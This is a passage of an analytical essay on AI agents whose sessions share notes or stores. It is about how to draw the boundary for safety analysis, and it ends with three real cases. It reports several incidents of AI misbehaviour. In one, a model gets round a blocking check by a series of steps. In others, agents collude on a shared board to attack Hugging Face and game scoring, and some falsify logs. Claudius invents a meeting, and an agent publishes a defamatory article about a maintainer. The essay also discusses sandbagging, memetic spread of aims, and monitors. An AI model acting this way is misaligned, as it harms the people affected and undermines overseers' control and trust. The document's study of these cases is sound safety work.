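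In another case, an automated check blocked the model from obtaining other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model got around the check through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI had built many of its controls to approve or block one action at a time, and it concluded that it also had to consider what outcome a sequence of actions was leading to.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far and can pause the session. After a pause, the user reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue.

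OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gives no rates and warns that the model may not try the same thing again in a replay, given randomness and an inexact copy of the environment. In one of the low-severity cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the command had no effect only because it timed out, so the rating seems to reflect what happened more than what the model attempted.

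Calls that share a transcript form one session, not a chain, even if they run for days. OpenAI describes a monitor that watches and pauses sessions. In the library system, a monitor that read all of session 57 would see the model follow a line in its note, run the tests and remove a function, but it couldn't tell whether the line came from a careful decision in session 12 or from a sentence that an outsider had planted in a bug report.

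The library's developer could fix much of this with little effort. Ninety notes of 2,000 tokens come to 180,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token context window, so a monitor could read the note's entire history before each release. The monitor should also get the harness's record of releases and messages, because the model may leave things out of its notes.

### Memories that nobody can list in advance

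*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives a more general reason to look beyond the session. Episodic memory is memory of particular events one took part in, such as a trip to Paris, not of facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Like Herd, DeChant expects developers to give agents memory because it is useful, but thinks it will make the agents harder to understand and control.

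One concern is that memory could help an agent deceive people over a long period, since it would have to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a crude form of memory, so this is weak evidence about the effect of keeping notes over 60 days. An agent with memory might also learn when audits usually happen and behave differently at those times.

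DeChant's other main concern is that nobody can know before deployment what an agent will remember, because that depends on what people and other agents do around it. Even an accurate memory can mislead an agent. A household robot might see its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's flat and later go in by itself, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked first. On the other hand, users could add memories of past mistakes as warnings. DeChant also points out that an agent's own history is easier to keep from it than most information, since the history isn't on the internet.

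DeChant proposes four principles: people should be able to interpret the memories, people should be able to add or delete them, the memories should be separable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The library's note meets the first three but not the last, because the model rewrites it in every session. The developer could keep each old note in an archive that the model can read but not change. An auditor could then see when a line first appeared and when a limit was removed.

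Testing the chain before deployment may still not be enough. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical model that only occasionally has an aim its developers would reject. In one session it writes a striking note that makes later sessions more likely to share the aim, and those sessions pass it on in the same way. Aims about influencing the future are especially likely to spread like this, because they give a session a reason to pass them on. An aim too rare for tests to find at launch could become common months later.

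Redwood Research argues that developers may find this hard to reproduce in advance. A deployment may run at a much larger scale than the testing budget allows. Even if testers could make up a memory store of the right size, it would lack the history of a real store, which has been through a long series of sessions in which the model kept some entries and dropped others. A tester can easily write 2,000 tokens that look like the library's note on day 60, but would find it much harder to guess which lines would have survived 89 rewritings.

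The library is small enough for the developer to run those rewritings, as in the 34 test chains. That may not be feasible for a company whose thousands of sessions share one store for a year, so tests during deployment become more important. Redwood Research suggests repeating audits as the store grows, dividing it into separate stores, resetting it occasionally, and running some sessions without it.

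It also suggests a monitor that has no access to the store and so can't pick up an unwanted aim from it. This monitor may miss a bad action because it lacks context. A monitor that reads all 90 notes has that context but could pick up the aim, so the library's developer has a good reason to run one of each. How much to spend on this is uncertain, because Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear real example.

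### What current tests measure

Most of the pre-release tests that developers describe in recent system cards cover a session or part of one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers challenging prompts, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and behaviour in realistic work environments. OpenAI also simulated its own staff's use of Codex to forecast misbehaviour in deployment. The card's section on unintended communication between agents comes closest to testing carried state. The tests there check whether the model searches for messages from other agents and engages with the ones it finds.

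Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports safety results for single responses, longer conversations, and work as an agent in Claude Code and on a computer. How the model compared with the earlier Claude Opus 5 depended on the unit. Its single responses were harmless slightly less often, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

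Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a much wider unit and considers the use of the company's models both internally and externally. One danger it assesses is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms by a small amount on each of many tasks. A reviewer who looked at one session would see only slightly disappointing work.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The unit of measurement is a single attempt at a task. A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can keep working towards one result, but the metric doesn't cover what builds up in a store over many tasks.

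### When the chain is too small

In the earlier fork, one branch promised a user that it would keep the old function until day 50, and the other, which could publish to the same users, removed it on day 37. An auditor has to examine both branches to find the failure, because every session in the first branch kept the promise and the second branch had made none.

A store that several chains can write to causes the same difficulty even when nothing malfunctions. Suppose the company uses ten chains to run ten libraries and lets the chains share a file of useful lessons. If one chain writes that a certain test is unnecessary, the other nine may stop running it.

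The best-documented real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack involved no self-set timers, so it is evidence about shared stores and not about models that schedule themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher who spent six days at OpenAI.

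OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had its own transcript and was meant to work in isolation. But they all installed software through the same internal package store, where any agent with permission to install software could also leave text. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

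ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the exercise requires. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

About ten hours after one agent set up the main board, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and handed over the research, and the second then coordinated hundreds of others. This closely resembles a handover in a chain, except that the successor was already running when it received the notes.

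Messages also stayed on the board when an agent's container was reset and its memory went back to an earlier state. Deleting them wasn't a lasting solution. On 6 July, OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased an earlier board, but agents in the new experiments had set up another within a day of starting because they could still write to the store.

The attack also shows how far agents that share a store can be from the independence assumed in the 8.6 per cent figure. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board took part at first, but participation rose quickly to more than 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a method that worked. That discovery would not have affected the other agents if they had been isolated.

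Scores for individual sessions would also have been misleading. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results would help the rest. Judged only by its own task, such an agent was a failure. These experiments are also a warning for anyone who relies on sessions being unwilling to make sacrifices for each other. The sacrifices may have been small, though, since the agents who recruited volunteers often approached those with little budget left, and one reminded a volunteer that it had no score left to lose.

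METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, because there were over a thousand and they were very long, and those agents made mistakes. The session logs were also not always complete. Most of the transcripts lacked a little of the activity, and in about 7 per cent the agents being studied had falsified parts of the record, apparently only in small tests. It is also unclear how much cooperation helped these agents, since they didn't find a general way to fool the scoring in the period METR studied.

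Even so, the transcripts were essential to the investigation. METR used them to trace messages on the board to the sessions that wrote and read them, which it could not have done with only the board or a single transcript.

### Names for instances

This kind of tracing is easier if each running copy of a model has an identifier that appears on everything it does. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes such identifiers. Each would refer to one copy instead of the whole model, much as a tail number refers to one aircraft, and would come with information such as the system card, records of earlier incidents, and links to related copies.

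They define an instance roughly as one chat session, and acknowledge that this leaves out memory. Other proposals include it. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), for example, defines an instance as the software and model together with their state, memory and history at a given time. The library system would need 90 identifiers under the session definition, but if memory counts, one could argue for a single identifier that lasts 60 days.

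Chan and colleagues offer a practical way to avoid the disagreement. They tentatively suggest that a saved conversation keep its identifier when a user reloads it, because earlier incidents may help explain what it does next. When a conversation branches, each branch gets a new identifier linked to its ancestor, and a merged instance is linked to all the instances it came from. They note that with these links, different definitions of an instance work equally well. Under either definition, an investigator can trace session 57 back to session 12.

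The identifiers also have to work outside the company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one organisation's systems, from global ones that anyone on the internet can refer to. A user whose program has stopped working can't tell which system "session 57" refers to, but could report the right one if each release had a global identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares identifiers to the process numbers in an operating system, which let an administrator monitor or restrict one running program. It points out that the access tokens many online services use can't connect a sub-agent's actions to the agent that created it.

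In the library's fork, linked identifiers would have shown the company that two branches came from session 29, but they wouldn't have given one branch any record of the other's promise. Someone could also break the links, for example by copying text into a new session by hand. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, partly because identifiers could expose users' private information or let attackers impersonate someone else's agent.

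Links to ancestors would have helped less in the Hugging Face attack. Most of the agents were connected because they read and wrote on the same board, not because one descended from another, so an investigator would also have needed a record of which instances had used the board.

### Where to draw the boundary

A workable rule is to draw the boundary around whatever shares writable state and can affect the outcome in question, and to keep session-level checks inside it. The developer starts with the outcome and lists the sessions that could bring it about. They then add everything that can write to what those sessions read, and stop when the remaining connections couldn't plausibly change the outcome. For the library, this gives different units for different outcomes:

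| Outcome to prevent | What belongs inside the boundary | Session-level check to keep |
|---|---|---|
| One session spends more than $20 | That session | The harness stops the session at $20 |
| The project spends more than $2,000 | Every session that draws on the budget, including accidental forks | The same $20 limit |
| The system publishes a faulty version | All sessions that can publish, their notes and files, and any chain or outsider whose text can reach them | The harness refuses a version that fails a test |
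| The system breaks a promise to a user | Every session that can make promises or publish, and one shared record of promises | The harness checks the record before each removal |

One objection is that the boundary could grow without end. Anyone on the internet can file a bug report, so in principle the library shares writable state with everyone. The developer has to judge which routes matter, and two careful people may disagree. A bug report that can lead to one small fix needs less attention than one whose text can end up in the note and guide 50 later sessions.

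The developer can also make the unit smaller by changing the system. If the ten libraries' chains can read the file of lessons but only a person can add to it, a mistake in one chain can't reach the others through that file. The same change to OpenAI's package store would have closed the main route between the agents, although METR found that some agents also used other routes.

Analyzing the whole chain doesn't replace the checks within each session. A monitor that reads all the notes might detect on day 36 that the plan to remove the function breaks a promise, but the harness still has to reject a particular request in session 57 to prevent the removal.

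## Three real chains judged step by step

We know who set the library system's timer and what its notes contained because the system is invented. Records of real systems have gaps, which can change the verdict. Ordinary software starts the next session in one of the three documented cases, customers' messages start it in another, and reminders that the model manages itself start it in the third.

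### A coding project that software restarts

Anthropic's post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes how to have Claude build a large program over hours or days, using a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, as the example. Given only a short request like this and a loop to run in, Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of a production-quality program. Sessions tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, so the next session had to guess what had happened to a half-built, undocumented feature. Later in a project, a session would see how much already existed and declare the job done.

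Anthropic's solution gives the first session its own prompt. That session sets up the project and expands the request into a list of over 200 features, all initially marked as failing. For example, one feature is that a user can open a new chat, type a question and get a reply. Every later session reads a progress file and the version history to find the state of the work, adds to the program, and leaves the code in good order. In the sample code, software starts the next session three seconds after the last one ends, and a person can pause the loop with a keystroke.

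The model therefore doesn't control when it runs. But in the first session it writes the list that determines what it builds in all the others, so the chain is partly self-chained.

The list gives later sessions a fixed standard for when the work is finished. Its weakness is that the model marks its own features as passing. In later work on a similar harness, Anthropic found that Claude tended to praise its own work even when it was obviously mediocre. A separate tester agent found real faults but still approved the work, and making it stricter took several rounds of new instructions. A feature wrongly marked as passing stays that way until a later session retests it.

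The model can also overwrite the list. Anthropic's team stored it as JSON, a data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than formatted text. But the format doesn't itself prevent a destructive edit, as AI Engineer (2026) points out in notes on a conference talk. A harness that accepted only changes to the pass marks would prevent one.

Even an accurate progress file can leave out failed approaches. In its advice on long scientific projects, Anthropic recommends recording what was tried and why it failed, because later sessions will otherwise try it again.

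Anthropic used restarts partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, and a fresh transcript prevented this. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so Anthropic dropped the restarts from the later harness and ran the whole build as one continuous session, with automatic summaries to save space. The same kind of project was therefore a chain of sessions with Sonnet 4.5 and a single session with Opus 4.5. It would be odd if that difference alone had changed the number of agents.

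The evidence for these designs comes from a small number of builds. In one comparison, Opus 4.5 working alone produced a game-making program whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The later harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a program with a playable game. This partly supports the sceptic who credits the harness with much of what a long project achieves, but it is only one pair of runs.

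### A shop that ran on messages

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put a model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted a month in early 2025, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. *Project Vend*, by the developer Willison, quotes the model's instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

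The shop's full history would have been too long for the context window, so Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for keeping notes, such as its balance and expected cash flow. Customers wrote to it on Slack. Anthropic doesn't specify what started a session when nobody wrote.

Claudius had notes, but its decisions did not last. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. A later session had to follow up to earn the $85 profit, and Anthropic lists the offer among the opportunities that Claudius ignored. The shop lost money overall, most steeply after Claudius bought a lot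 of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

A false record may even have made the chain more stable. On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then wrote in its notes that it had met with security, who supposedly said that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, but after Claudius gave employees this explanation, it stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, so the note may have helped or may only have coincided with the recovery.

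Anthropic's December report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when the business also opened in New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on 4.5. It had a customer database, could always see what each item had cost, and could set itself reminders. The reminders gave Claudius some control over its later work, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it used them.

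Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to use research tools to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. This procedure was part of the standing instructions, whereas in the first phase a good resolution lasted only if later sessions retained and followed it.

Claudius's eagerness to please survived the changes of model, apparently without help from the notes. Anthropic suspects that it comes from Claude's training to be helpful. A plan at the shop lapsed within days, whereas in the library example one plan lasted while nearly everything else in the notes changed.

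Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message, it gave revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the gap to a $15,000 target as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small.

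The two agents could also keep each other going. Staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night, and one such exchange had reached "eternal transcendence" after nearly 13 hours by the agents' own count. Neither agent needed a timer, presumably because each message gave the other something to answer. A developer who checked only for self-set alarms would have missed the loop.

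People still did much of the work. They stocked the shelves, and Claudius could pay for goods only through a person. They also stopped several mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a contract fixing the January price of 400 pounds of onions until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another time, staff convinced Claudius that a colleague had won a vote to become the real chief executive, and the people running the project had to take control back.

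### A coding agent that attacked a maintainer

OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to a computer and to messaging apps. The United Nations University credits it with bringing agents to people who don't write code. Each agent has a file called SOUL.md that describes its personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit the file.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands each contribution, and because he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and that mixed research into his past work with invented details. It later apologised, and continued proposing changes to other projects.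 *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts by Shambaugh (2026), is the main account. He was the target, but much of the dispute took place in public on GitHub, where matplotlib is developed, and the journalist Mossdorf also reported on it in *WTF*.

Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) dates the agent's GitHub account to 31 January. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, so it ran for a little over two weeks in all. Shambaugh used public records to reconstruct a 59-hour stretch in which the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night. The agent published the attack eight hours into that stretch.

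The operator later came forward anonymously and explained that they had told the agent to create reminders with cron, a standard scheduler, for almost everything it did, such as finding projects, proposing changes and checking for replies. They had also told it to manage those reminders itself. Rathbun was therefore self-chained in timing as well as instructions, although a person had ordered it to be. Unlike a self-paced `/loop` in Claude Code, cron jobs normally repeat until somebody removes them. If Rathbun's reminders did the same, it would have kept running by default.

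Besides the reminders, later sessions inherited SOUL.md, the agent's other files, its accounts, and a blog where the operator had asked it to reflect on its work. SOUL.md stated that the agent woke up fresh each session and that these files were "how you persist". After the attack, the agent posted a list of lessons on the blog that included "Fight back". A later session that read the blog could have taken this as advice, so even a public website can be carried state. It is unknown whether any session did so, and Shambaugh reports no further attacks.

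The file's only rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private information. If that rule was already there when the agent wrote the article, it was probably in the agent's input. The file also contained instructions not to "stand down" and to push back against bullying, so it gave the agent grounds for both restraint and retaliation.

The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no company could see everything the agent did. Rathbun apparently remained recognisable throughout, which fits Keeling and Street's view that several models can sustain one character. But the public record doesn't show which model ran when, so one of them may have written nearly everything that made the character recognisable.

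### How much the operator steered it

The operator said they supervised the agent very little and mostly replied to it in five to ten words. When the agent told them about comments on its proposals, they usually told it to respond without asking them. So the agent did bring some matters to a person, who left it to handle them. After the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally.

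The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up. One line of their statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads as though they did tell the agent what to say, but it comes between two denials, so a "not" is probably missing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. He thinks the research and writing happened too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. The apology and the lack of further attacks also don't fit a prank. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, and could have made up both the statement and the copy of SOUL.md.

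The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that software was running the agent, since a person would have had to sleep. They are much weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have sent a message at any point. The agent's account doesn't settle this either. The agent wrote that the operator's guidance came only after the attack, but Shambaugh notes that it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

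Even if nobody ordered the attack, the operator may have made one likely. Some lines in SOUL.md contain mistakes that suggest a human author, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" Others read like a model's writing, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some lines and the agent added others. He had asked for a dated history of the file, which could show how it changed, but the operator shared only one version.

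### The verdicts

| Judgement | Coding harness | Project Vend | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system stateful? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it one agent? | One in the sense of following a single plan | One recognisable character whose plans often lapse; the second phase adds other agents | Probably one in aim and character, across several models |
| Is it a tool or an agent? | An agent within its project; closer to a tool if a person reviews the finished program | An agent with customers; close to a tool when it buys stock | An agent, though the attack may have been an order |
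| Would a claim of myopia hold? | No for the system; untested for a session | Doubtful for the system; untested for a session | No for the system; untested for a session, and the models are unknown |
| What should one analyse? | The whole project, including its files and pass marks | The shop, with all its agents, its customers' messages and its staff | The agent's sessions, files, reminders and accounts, and the operator |

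Careful judges should agree that all three chains are stateful, even though nobody has published removal tests for them. They could still disagree about which store matters. If someone deleted the coding harness's progress file, a new session might recover much of its content from the version history. Rathbun's blog would still describe a scientific coder with a grievance if SOUL.md were deleted.

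Two judges could agree on every fact about the shop and still disagree about whether Claudius was one agent. One would point to the discount codes and argue that a system that drops its own policy within days is a loose series of responses. The other could reply that a human shopkeeper who keeps giving in to friendly customers is still one person. For a safety argument about long schemes, the first judge has the better case, because a scheme needs plans that last. A company worried about customers exploiting Claudius should pay more attention to its habit of giving in, which did last. The persistence scores could make these judgments more exact, but they require a log of what was in the model's input at each step. For Rathbun, the only activity records Shambaugh could obtain covered its actions on GitHub.

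Whether the coding harness is a tool depends on where its work ends. It edits files and runs tests without asking, so by Karnofsky's test it seems to be an agent. But if it only delivers a program that a person inspects before anyone uses it, the whole system is more like a map that suggests a route. Yudkowsky's objection applies here again, because a reviewer faced with 200 features may have to take much of the program on trust.

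For Rathbun, the answer depends partly on the operator. Shambaugh puts the chance that an OpenClaw agent was running at all at 95 per cent, but the chance that it attacked him on its own initiative at only 75 per cent. The verdict on state depends only on whether an agent was running. Anyone who cites the attack as proof that such systems form hostile plans must also assume that the agent acted on its own initiative and that the article was a means to an end. Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to bully its way into the software. A developer could check this with Kenton and colleagues' method, by running copies of the agent in a test environment where the maintainer has announced that closed requests stay closed and that nobody on the project reads blogs. If the copies attacked him just as often despite the announcement, the article was probably more an imitation of online quarrels than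 a way to get code accepted.

Myopia is harder to judge because the behaviour is misleading in all three cases. The coding sessions first left half-built features behind, probably because they attempted too much. After Anthropic changed the prompts they tidied up, probably because they were following instructions, so neither behaviour is good evidence of how much they cared about their successors. Claudius gave up future profit to satisfy whoever was writing to it, but a strong tendency to please people would explain that without any indifference to the future. Rathbun's article looks far-sighted if it was meant to change a later decision, and short-sighted if it was only a reaction to the last message. Details of training would help to settle this, but they would have to come from the vendors, and nobody knows which vendors to ask about Rathbun.

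The rule about shared writable state determines the unit, but the cases differ in whether anyone could apply it. In the coding harness, one developer can read the list, the progress file and the code. At the shop, tests of Claudius alone would not have revealed the overnight conversations, but Anthropic and Andon Labs could see both agents' messages. In Rathbun's case, each model provider could see only the calls to its own models, and GitHub could see the agent's public actions but not its files or reminders. Only the operator had access to the whole chain, and they had set up the blog so they could read its posts instead of getting messages.
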